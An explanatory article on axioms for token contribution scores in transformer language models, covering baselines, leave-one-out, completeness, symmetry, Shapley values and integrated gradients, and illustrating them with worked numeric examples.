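# Axioms for token contribution scores in transformers

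## What is a token contribution score?

A token contribution score is a number that measures how much one piece of an input text contributed to one output of a language model. If a model classifies a film review as positive, the scores might show that "wonderful" contributed a lot to that classification and that "slow" counted slightly against it. Developers use these scores to debug wrong predictions, look for biases and, more recently, trace an answer back to the passage in a long prompt that produced it.

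Many methods compute these scores, and their results often disagree. In one comparison of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Partly for this reason, researchers have proposed axioms, which are formal requirements that an acceptable score should meet. One such axiom is that the scores of all tokens add up to the output. Most current language models are transformers, and whether a method meets an axiom often depends on details of how a transformer computes.

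### From tokens to an output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. It then keeps one vector for each position in the text and updates it layer by layer.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the updates as a series of additions. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the existing vector at a position. This addition is called a residual connection, and the running total is that position's residual stream.

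An attention block consists of several attention heads that work side by side. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may read, and divides by the square root of the number of dimensions. The softmax function then exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their total. The results are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the average of the values under these weights:

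output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where aᵢ is the attention weight of token i and vᵢ its value. One more matrix turns this average into an update to the residual stream.

The feed-forward block multiplies a vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Modern models also normalise the vector before each block. LayerNorm, the classic version, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result by learned amounts. Llama 2 and other recent models use RMSNorm, a variant that leaves out the subtraction.

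Tokens mix only in the attention heads. Normalisation works on one position at a time, and so does the feed-forward block, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out, whereas a head in a text-generating model reads the current position and all earlier ones. Attention was therefore the obvious place to look for contributions. According to *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), a typical analysis took the attention weight to be the contribution of one token to another. This is a problem because, after the first layer, the vector at the fifth position holds information from other tokens as well as the fifth, so a weight on that position in layer 20 is not a weight on the fifth token alone.

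### The explained output

At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A classifier does the same with one logit for each class.

A contribution score explains a single number, called the explained output. This is usually the logit of the predicted class or next token, though some researchers prefer the probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit has no absolute scale, as Ferrando and colleagues note. An input token that raised every logit by 2 could therefore get a high score for the predicted word without making that word more likely. One remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, which means explaining why the model predicted one word rather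 than a particular other word. For long answers, the explained output can also be the log-probability of the whole response, as in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026).

Many methods first score every dimension of every embedding, which can produce thousands of numbers per token that must then be combined into one score. Suppose a token has the two-dimensional embedding (1, 2), and the gradient of the output being explained, meaning its rate of change as each of the two numbers grows, is (3, −1). Multiplying dimension by dimension gives 3 and −2, which sum to 1. This dot product is the score known as Gradient × Input. The other common choice is the length (norm) of the gradient vector, here √10, or about 3.2. The norm is never negative, so it cannot show that a token counted against the output. The dot product can be negative, and it equals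 the total of the separate dimension scores, which matters for any requirement about sums.

### Baselines

When we say that a token contributed 3, we are comparing the actual input with a baseline, which is another input where the token made no contribution. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defined the scores as explaining a prediction at an input relative to a baseline input. They reasoned that people assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence, so a method has to represent absence somehow. They used a black picture as the baseline for images and an embedding of all zeros for text.

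The zero embedding is a slightly odd choice, since an all-zero vector is not a valid input to a text model. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limiting case of unimportance. Other options are a mask token, an average input or a paraphrase of the sentence.

Different baselines can give different scores that are both correct, because each score measures a change from a different starting point. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a function that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, at the point where both equal 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves f at 0, so an even split of ½ each is natural. Against the baseline (1, 0), only the second input has changed, so it gets the full 1 and the first gets 0.

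A harder problem is that the baseline may never have appeared in the model's training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks all have this flaw, so the model's response to them reflects how it extrapolates rather than what the original token contributed. They trained their model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked positions, so a mask does represent missing information for that model, but this isn't guaranteed for most others.

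### Leave-one-out scores

The most direct way to measure a contribution is to take the token away and see what happens. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write the leave-one-out score of token i as

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

where f is the explained output and x the full input. A positive score means that the output falls when the token goes. You and colleagues treat this score as the reference that cheaper methods should approximate. The expense is one run of the model for each token, which is a lot for a long document. Liaw and colleagues have an algorithm whose number of runs does not grow with the length of the prompt, provided that the output responds smoothly enough to partial masking. They tried it on a small retrieval task with twelve chunks of text.

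Deleting token i from the text also shifts every later token to a new position. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by leaving the token in place and masking it in every attention head. Liaw and colleagues show that masking the token in every head of every layer gives exactly the same result as deleting it while the other tokens keep their positions. Within a single head, the masked token's weight drops to zero, and the softmax increases all the remaining weights by the same factor so that they still sum to one. *WISH* (2026) derives this step for models that process images and text.

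### One attention head, two tokens

A single attention head that reads two tokens is enough to produce a disagreement. Let the values be plain numbers, 4 for the first token and 2 for the second, and let the attention weights be 0.75 and 0.25. Take the head's output as the explained output:

0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5

The obvious way to divide 3.5 between the two tokens is to give each its own term in the sum, so the first gets 3 and the second gets 0.5.

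Leave-one-out gives different scores. Masking the first token raises the second token's attention weight from 0.25 to 1, so the output becomes 2 and the first token's score is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. Masking the second token changes the output to 4, so the second token's score is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5.

| | Value | Attention weight | Share of the sum | Output when masked | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
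| First token | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Second token | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.5 |

The second token's score is therefore slightly positive or slightly negative, depending on the method. The methods disagree because attention averages the token values. The second token adds 0.5 to the sum, but it also takes up a quarter of the attention, which would otherwise go to a token with a higher value. With two tokens, the leave-one-out score is a₁(v₁ − v₂) for the first and a₂(v₂ − v₁) for the second. This method compares each token with the other, so a token with a below-average value always gets a negative score, even when its term in the sum is positive.

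Leave-one-out scores have their own weakness. If both values are 4, masking either token leaves the output at 4, so both tokens score zero even though together they produced the whole output. The split gives them 3 and 1. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) raises the more general objection that when two parts of the input do the same essential job and one would be enough, leaving out one at a time makes both look worthless.

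### Faithfulness and perturbation tests

One might ask which of the two results is faithful. Scores are faithful to the degree that they reflect what the model does, rather than what a person would find convincing. A reader of the film review might expect "wonderful" to matter most, but if the model relied on the director's name, faithful scores would rank the name highest.

That definition is still too loose to settle the two-token case. Madsen and colleagues tighten it by making faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance for error. The scores must predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the interventions. In the example, whether the split meets the first condition depends on the intervention. If the intervention sets a token's value to zero and leaves the attention weights alone, the output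 falls by 3 for the first token and by 0.5 for the second, exactly as the split predicts. If the intervention masks the token instead, the split is off by 1.5 for the first token and by 1 for the second, where it also has the wrong sign, while the leave-one-out scores are right by construction. For the second token, −0.5 is the better score if the question is what would have happened without that token in the prompt, and 0.5 is the right one if the question is which terms made up the sum.

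Researchers mostly check faithfulness with perturbation tests. They rank the tokens by score, remove them in that order, and record the explained output as they go. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly when the highest-scored tokens are removed first and slowly when the lowest-scored are removed first. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports the area between these two curves among its measures. An insertion test starts from a fully perturbed input and restores the highest-scored tokens first. Other versions remove only the top few tokens (comprehensiveness) or keep only those (sufficiency). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often each of these changes the model's prediction and compares the counts with the effect of removing tokens at random.

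None of these tests would distinguish the two sets of scores in the example. Both sets rank the first token above the second, so the tester removes the tokens in the same order and gets the same curve. A score's size and sign matter only if they change the ranking. Some scoring rules discard even more information. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) ranks tokens by the absolute size of their scores, and after rescaling the deletion curve, it replaces each point with the lowest value reached so far. The resulting curve would not show a rise in the output, such as the one from 3.5 to 4 when the second token is removed.

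Perturbation tests also have the problem with baselines. If removing a token lowers the output, the token may have been important, or the model may be reacting to an input unlike its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of the altered data, faults in the model and faults in the scoring method. They therefore turned to axioms, which one can check by proof without removing anything.

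One possible requirement for the two-token head is that the scores add up to the output, measured from zero. The split meets this requirement, since 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, but the leave-one-out scores don't, since 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Another possible requirement is that each score equal the effect of masking its token, which the leave-one-out scores meet and the split doesn't. No pair of scores can meet both requirements, because the two masking effects sum to 1 and the output is 3.5.

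## What do the axioms require?

The requirement that scores add up to the output comes from economics. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley studied how the members of a group should divide what they earn together, and proposed a few conditions that any division should meet. Economists later applied the same approach to shared costs. If three towns build one water system, a cost-sharing rule sets how much each town pays, given how much water it wants. Robert Aumann and Shapley published such a rule in 1974 for demands of any size.

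Researchers now use both rules to explain neural networks (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*). The model's output replaces the cost, the inputs replace the demands, and the scores replace the shares of the cost. SHAP, a family of methods from 2017, uses the Shapley value, which adds the tokens one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output when each token is added. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the same year, is the Aumann–Shapley rule. It adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

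In the formulas below, φᵢ(f) is the score of token i, f is the output being explained, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. Game theorists replace f with a payoff function v, where v(S) is the output when only the tokens in the set S are present. Most of the axioms come from work on inputs that are single numbers, but a token is a vector. Adding up the scores of a token's dimensions preserves completeness, linearity and the null player axiom. Sensitivity needs restating for tokens because swapping one token changes many numbers at once.

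### Axioms about the total

Completeness fixes what the scores add up to:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Game theorists call this efficiency. They write the right-hand side as the payoff of the full set of tokens, because they set the payoff of the empty set to zero. It is called local accuracy in SHAP and summation-to-delta in DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation at the baseline. For methods that average over many baselines, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) replaces f(x′) with the average output over those baselines.

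Sundararajan and colleagues recommend completeness when the output's numeric value matters, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that it makes a score's size and sign meaningful, so that −0.5 means the token lowered the output by 0.5. Completeness alone doesn't guarantee this, because it fixes only the sum of the scores. In the two-token head, scores of 3 and 0.5 satisfy it, but so would 100 and −96.5.

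Layer-wise conservation comes from relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backward through the network as shares. It requires the same total at every layer:

sum of scores at layer l = sum of scores at layer l + 1 = f(x)

Conservation and completeness differ in two ways, although writers often use the terms interchangeably. Conservation requires the scores to have the same total at every layer, while completeness constrains only the total at the tokens. Scores that total 3.5 at the output, 2 halfway down the network and 3.5 at the tokens are therefore complete but not conserved. The required total also differs, since conserved scores sum to f(x) and complete scores sum to the change in f from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list completeness as a consequence of conservation, which is correct when the output at the baseline is zero.

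### Axioms about a single token

Sensitivity concerns the case where the input and the baseline differ in one token only:

if xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ, all other tokens are the same, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then φᵢ ≠ 0

Suppose the baseline is the film review with a mask in place of "wonderful". If the model gives the two texts different outputs, "wonderful" must get a nonzero score. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the axiom to show what is wrong with plain gradients. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2. But the function is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient and Gradient × Input are both zero at x = 2.

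The null player axiom covers the opposite case:

if f does not depend on xᵢ, then φᵢ = 0

The null player axiom has more names than any other. Friedman, in his work on cost sharing, calls it "dummy". Sundararajan and colleagues call it "sensitivity(b)" and use "sensitivity(a)" for the axiom about a single changed token. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses "nullity". Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, call it "sensitivity", so their results about "completeness and sensitivity" concern completeness and the null player axiom.

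The condition has to hold for every possible input. The graph paper writes it as "if ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0", which is easy to misread as a statement about the gradient only at the input under study. Under that reading, the ReLU function would need a score of zero, but sensitivity requires a nonzero score. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that a version of the axiom restricted to a neighbourhood of the input contradicts completeness. Their example is a step function of two coordinates that is 0 when the first coordinate is negative and 1 otherwise, with a negative baseline. Well past the step, the function is flat in both coordinates, so the local axiom sets both scores to zero, but completeness requires them to sum to 1.

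Read correctly, the axiom seldom applies to a transformer, because almost any token that a head can read takes some attention away from the others and so affects the output on some input. The game-theoretic version applies more often because it covers only subsets of the given text: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0. A token that equals its baseline value satisfies this condition, however much the model uses that position on other inputs. In SHAP, the resulting zero is a separate axiom called missingness.

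### Axioms about comparisons

Symmetry requires equal scores for tokens that play interchangeable parts:

if swapping inputs i and j never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then φᵢ = φⱼ

In game theory the condition is instead that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither token. This condition can hold where the version for functions does not apply. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, at the point (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Either input alone leaves the output at 0 and both together give 1, so the inputs are interchangeable under the game version and each has a Shapley value of ½. The version for functions does not apply because 1 and 3 are different values. Integrated gradients gives the whole 1 to the first input, which limits the output. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer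 is "somewhat subjective".

Linearity links the scores of different functions:

φᵢ(αf + βg) = αφᵢ(f) + βφᵢ(g)

The usual reason for requiring linearity is that if a prediction is the mean of two models' outputs, its scores should be the mean of their scores. For language models, linearity is also useful when the explained output is the difference between two logits, because each token's score for the difference is then the difference between its scores for the two logits. Additivity, the version in Friedman's cost-sharing theorem, covers only unweighted sums. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim use "linearity" for an even weaker requirement that applies only to additive models, where each input contributes a separate term.

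Implementation invariance compares two networks:

if f(x) = g(x) for every x, then φᵢ(f) = φᵢ(g)

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed implementation invariance, arguing that credit for an output should not depend on how the network computes it. Cost sharing needed no such axiom because a cost function has no inner workings. The axiom is also unnecessary for any score written as φᵢ(f), since that notation defines the score as depending only on the function f. Lundstrom and colleagues note that one could widen their definition of a scoring method so that scores can also depend on the implementation.

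| Axiom | Requirement in brief | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) | Efficiency, local accuracy, summation-to-delta |
| Layer-wise conservation | The total is f(x) at every layer | Conservation |
| Sensitivity | A lone change that alters the output gets a nonzero score | Sensitivity(a) |
| Null player | A token that never matters gets zero | Dummy, nullity, sensitivity(b), sometimes "sensitivity" |
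| Linearity | Scores of a weighted sum are the weighted sum of scores | Additivity (plain sums only) |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable tokens get equal scores | Symmetry-preserving |
| Implementation invariance | Equal functions get equal scores | Model invariance |

### Everything to the first token

A deliberately bad rule helps show what each axiom excludes. It gives the first token the entire change, f(x) − f(x′), and every other token zero. In the two-token head, the scores are 3.5 and 0.

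The rule satisfies completeness, linearity (doubling f doubles the change) and implementation invariance (it uses only two outputs). A version that assigns all of f(x) to the first position at every layer also satisfies layer-wise conservation. So scores can satisfy three of the most quoted axioms, along with the one people often regard as the strictest, and still contain no information about what each token contributed.

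The rule gives the first token all the credit even when only the second differs from the baseline, so sensitivity excludes it. The null player axiom excludes it when the output depends only on the second token, and symmetry excludes it when two interchangeable tokens share a nonzero change in the output.

A simple repair is to start at the baseline, switch the tokens on from left to right, and give each one the change in output that it causes. When both tokens of the head are masked, there is nothing to average, so the output is zero by convention. Switching on the first token raises the output to 4, and adding the second lowers it to 3.5, so the scores are 4 and −0.5. This rule satisfies completeness, sensitivity, null player, linearity and implementation invariance. It still fails symmetry because the scores depend on the order in which the tokens are switched on. From right to left, the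 scores are 1.5 and 2.

### Which axioms follow from others, and which conflict

Completeness does not imply sensitivity, although Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that it does, and Sarpong and Commey repeat the claim. The argument is that if only one token changed, the scores must sum to the effect of that change, so that token must get credit for it. But completeness allows a method to credit a token that did not change. The first-token rule, for example, is complete but not sensitive. Lundstrom and colleagues supplied the missing condition, that a token equal to its baseline value gets a score of zero. Integrated gradients meets this condition because its formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

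Sensitivity does not imply completeness either. Leave-one-out scores, computed by replacing one token at a time with its baseline, satisfy sensitivity by construction. They also satisfy null player, linearity and symmetry, and fail only completeness.

Without a baseline, completeness contradicts the null player axiom. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove this with a model that returns the same number, say 5, for every input. The null player axiom makes every score zero because no part of the input affects the output, but completeness requires the scores to sum to 5. A baseline removes the contradiction because the scores then have to sum to 5 − 5 = 0. Exact layer-wise conservation has the same problem as completeness without a baseline, because it also distributes all of f(x). Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change a model's predictions, but a method without a baseline must then distribute the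 extra 5 among the tokens.

Completeness also sets the scale of the scores. The Shapley value satisfies null player, symmetry and linearity, but so do twice the Shapley value, a score of zero for every token, and the Banzhaf value, which averages a token's effect over all subsets of the other tokens with equal weight. For example, a classifier might output 1 if "New", "York" and "Times" are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word changes the output only when the other two are present, which is one of the four subsets of the other words, so its Banzhaf value is ¼ and the total is ¾. Leave-one-out gives each word 1, for a total of 3. The Shapley value gives each word ⅓, for a total of 1, as completeness requires.

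A stronger form of symmetry contradicts the other axioms. The ordinary axiom applies only when the two inputs have equal values. Taimeskhanov and Garreau considered dropping that condition, so that two inputs must get equal scores whenever the function treats them alike, whatever their values. They proved, using step functions, that no method can satisfy this together with completeness, null player and linearity. A sum shows why. Take f = x₁ + x₂ at (3, 1), with a zero baseline. The term x₁ depends only on the first input, so null player and completeness give that input a score of 3. In the same way, the term x₂ gives the second input a score of 1. By linearity, the scores for f are then 3 and 1. But swapping the inputs doesn't change the sum, so strong symmetry and completeness require scores of 2 and 2.

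The phrase "strong symmetry" also has a second meaning, which leads to no contradiction. In the preprint of *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) require only that if two inputs swap both values and baselines, they also swap scores. For example, the two inputs to a sum get scores of 3 and 1 at (3, 1), and 1 and 3 at (1, 3).

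### How much three axioms settle

The sum example extends to any model without interactions, where the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each token. For such a model, completeness, null player and linearity together require each token's score to equal the change in its own term. Methods that satisfy all three axioms can differ only in how they score interactions, where the effect of one token depends on another.

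Taimeskhanov and Garreau draw a more critical conclusion from related mathematics. They show that for a smooth function, any such method produces scores of the form

gradient × (x − x′) + the scores of a remainder

where the remainder collects the curvature of f. If f is linear, the remainder vanishes and every method becomes Gradient × Input measured from the baseline. They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and that known faults of Gradient × Input may carry over to every method that obeys them.

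This seems too strong for a transformer. Their bound on the remainder grows with the model's curvature and the number of inputs, and it also assumes that a small change in f produces only a small change in the scores. A model with many attention layers is far from linear and has thousands of input numbers, so the bound allows a remainder much larger than the gradient term, and the axioms leave much about the scores undetermined.

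### What the Shapley theorem proves

Shapley's theorem shows that adding symmetry to completeness, null player and linearity leaves exactly one possible set of scores for any payoff function that is zero on the empty set. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which builds every such payoff function from simple games that have value 1 when all members of some group are present and 0 otherwise.

The two-token head needs three such games. When a mask removes a token from attention, the payoffs are 4 for the first token alone, 2 for the second alone and 3.5 for both. That is the same as a payment of 4 for having the first token, 2 for having the second, and −2.5 for having both together. Null player and completeness give the 4 to the first token and the 2 to the second. Symmetry and completeness divide the −2.5 equally. Linearity adds the pieces:

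first token: 4 − 1.25 = 2.75
second token: 2 − 1.25 = 0.75

Only the division of the −2.5 between the two tokens was undecided, and symmetry requires splitting it equally. The resulting scores are also the average of those the repaired first-token rule gives for the two orders, (4, −0.5) and (1.5, 2).

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, derived the Shapley value from different axioms. According to Sarpong and Commey, these are local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Consistency means that if a token's effect on every subset is at least as large in one model as in another, its score in the first model must be at least as large as in the second.

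The theorem takes the payoff function as given. Suppose that removing a token sets its value to zero and leaves the attention weights alone. The payoffs are then 3 for the first token, 0.5 for the second and 3.5 for both. There is no interaction to divide, so the unique Shapley scores are 3 and 0.5, the simple split of the sum. The same four axioms give 2.75 and 0.75 under one payoff function and 3 and 0.5 under the other. They therefore require a particular score only after someone has decided what it means for a token to be absent. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based explanation.

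### What the integrated gradients theorems prove

The corresponding argument for integrated gradients needed two corrections. It starts from path methods, which follow a path from the baseline to the input and credit each input feature with the changes in output caused by changing that feature along the path. Integrated gradients uses the straight line. Switching tokens on one at a time from left to right follows a path with right-angled corners. A path is monotone if no feature ever reverses direction along it.

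Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, null player and implementation invariance, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

For the first claim they relied on a theorem about cost sharing. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) proved directly that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods, and Friedman had shown earlier that the dummy axiom forces a weighted average of paths. In cost sharing, a larger demand never lowers the total cost and nobody's share is negative, whereas a network's output can fall when an input grows. Lundstrom and colleagues showed in 2022 that the theorem therefore does not carry over to networks and that the claim is false.

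The counterexample is a path that turns back. Take f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and let the path go once around the unit square before ending at the input: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1). The output rises by 1 twice while x₂ is increasing and falls by 1 once while x₁ is decreasing. The scores are therefore −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which sum to the correct total of 1. The method also satisfies the other three axioms, but no average of monotone paths could give x₁ a negative score here, because raising x₁ never lowers the output on this square.

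The repair is to add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the methods satisfying this axiom along with completeness, linearity and null player are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds to f a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem, and then subtracts the linear function's scores. They left open whether the four original axioms alone admit any method that is not an average of path methods.

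An earlier theorem included a condition of this kind, called "conditional nonnegativity". In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved that only one method satisfies this and their other axioms for functions built from products such as x₁x₂, with no variable squared, plus separate terms for each variable.

Even after the repair, the theorem does not uniquely determine integrated gradients, because the Shapley value is also an average over monotone paths, one for each order of the tokens.

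The second claim failed because symmetry constrains so few cases. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a path can satisfy the axiom by being straight whenever two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, even if it curves otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example in which each input's speed depends on the distance it has to travel. On f = x₁x₂ at (1, ½), with a zero baseline, that path yields scores of 0.4 and 0.1, while integrated gradients yields 0.25 and 0.25. Both methods satisfy symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's milder version of strong symmetry doesn't rule out every rival path either.

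Together with symmetry, affine scale invariance, an axiom from cost sharing, rules out paths that aren't straight. Under this axiom, a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the scores as long as the model makes the matching conversion. Any input and baseline that differ in every coordinate can be rescaled to (1, 1, …) and (0, 0, …), so the path must have the same shape for all such pairs. At (1, 1, …) all the coordinates are equal, so symmetry forces a straight line.

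Lundstrom and Razaviyayn collected this and several other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients. Their results for networks with ReLU cover softmax layers and residual connections, so they reach the main parts of a transformer. Each set contains at least one assumption that does most of the work:

| Added to the common axioms | What the addition settles |
|---|---|
| A single monotone path, symmetry, scale invariance | Excludes the Shapley value, which averages many paths |
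| Proportionality, scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | If f depends only on the sum of the inputs, scores are proportional to inputs |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Equal slopes everywhere mean equal scores per unit of change |
| Shares for products of powers, continuity | States how integrated gradients divides each product |

For the function f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, the total to divide is 64. The slope is the same in both inputs at every point, so proportionality and symmetric monotonicity both require scores of 16 and 48, in the ratio of 1 to 3. The Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Proportionality comes from thinking of the inputs as dollars paid into one fund, which makes 16 and 48 obviously fair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks more sensible for costs than for machine learning, and it is hard to see why the numbers in two word embeddings should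 be treated as having the same unit.

The theorem about products assumes more of its result than the others do. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both inputs equal to 2 and a baseline of zero, the output is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives half to each input. Integrated gradients gives 100/101 to the first and 1/101 to the second, in proportion to the exponents. The axiom requires division in proportion to the exponents, and continuity extends this from products to all functions that a power series can approximate. The proof is sound, but it would persuade only a reader who already preferred that division. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is one best method, and they suggest reading the special axioms as descriptions of the settings in which integrated gradients is preferable.

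### Starting from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to make that choice openly. They keep linearity, drop completeness and null player, and start with functions simple enough that one can decide their scores directly. With two inputs between 0 and 1, such a function is 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. One option is to give the first input, x₁, a score equal to the rectangle's height if x₁ lies within its width, and zero otherwise. The score uses the height because, when the rectangle is tall, almost any x₂ falls within it, so the position of x₁ matters more.

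Sums of small rectangles can approximate any continuous function. By linearity, the score for such a sum is the sum of the rectangles' scores, and a continuity assumption extends the result to the function itself. Given the decision above, the score of x₁ is the average output over all values of x₂ with x₁ held fixed, which statisticians call partial dependence. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each input scores ½, as it does under the Shapley value with a zero baseline. For a model that always returns 5, each input scores 5, so the scores sum to 10 even though neither input affects the output.

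A different decision about the rectangles leads to a different method, and in this framework choosing a method amounts to choosing how much weight each possible input receives. Equal weights would be an odd choice for a language model, since most points in embedding space correspond to no text. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also recover methods that weight inputs by how often they occur in the data. These methods avoid that problem, but their scores depend on a dataset as well as on the model.

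## What do integrated gradients and Shapley values guarantee for tokens?

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, null player, linearity and symmetry. The proofs take as given a baseline for integrated gradients and a payoff function for the Shapley value, but text has no obvious candidate for either. Exact scores also take a lot of computation with both methods, so most published scores are approximations.

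### Why integrated gradients add up

Integrated gradients multiply how far an input has moved from the baseline by the average gradient along the way. For dimension j of token i's embedding, the score is

IGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The token's score is the sum over its dimensions.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus: integrating a function's rate of change gives its total change. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a point α of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

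g′(α) = Σ (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × ∂f/∂xᵢⱼ

with the sum running over every dimension of every token. Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the scores. Integrating the left side gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

The other axioms have short proofs. If f never depends on a token, the gradient with respect to that token is zero everywhere, so its score is zero. The scores are linear in f because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. The formula depends on the network only through the gradients of f, so networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Two interchangeable inputs with the same value and the same baseline stay equal all along the line, so their gradients match and they get equal scores. If only one token differs from the baseline, the factor x − x′ is zero for all the others, so completeness gives that token the whole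 change in f.

All this assumes that the gradient exists almost everywhere on the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an exception, f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The two inputs are equal all along the line, so the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on it and the scores are undefined. A transformer would rarely hit such a case, since softmax is smooth and the line would have to run along a kink rather than cross it.

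To apply the formula to the two-token head, we need to know how each embedding produces an attention weight. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers: the raw attention score that goes into the softmax, and the value. Let the first token be (ln 3, 4) and the second (0, 2). The softmax then gives the usual weights of 0.75 and 0.25. With a zero baseline, the first token's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75 along the line and averages 0.631, so the scores are

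first token: 4 × 0.631 + 0.238 = 2.76
second token: 2 × 0.369 + 0 = 0.74

The 0.238 is the first token's credit for drawing attention to itself. The total is 3.5, as it should be.

Subtracting ln 3 from both raw attention scores gives the tokens (0, 4) and (−ln 3, 2). Shifting every attention score equally doesn't change the softmax weights, so the output stays the same. But now only the second token's attention score differs from zero. That token gets the 0.238, because lowering its attention score moves attention to the token with the higher value. The contribution scores become 2.52 and 0.98. Both the old and new pairs satisfy completeness, and they differ only because the zero baseline has a different position relative to the two tokens.

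### Zero, padding or mask

Sundararajan and colleagues used zero embeddings as the baseline for text, although they left the start and end markers unchanged in their translation model. Later work on language models often used the padding token, a filler that brings short texts up to a common length. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) still gives the padding token as the typical baseline.

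Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using the mask token as the baseline instead of the padding token. A model doesn't learn a meaning for padding, so the padding embedding could happen to be close to a particular word. The mask token replaces many different words during training, so its embedding should ideally be no closer to one word than to another.

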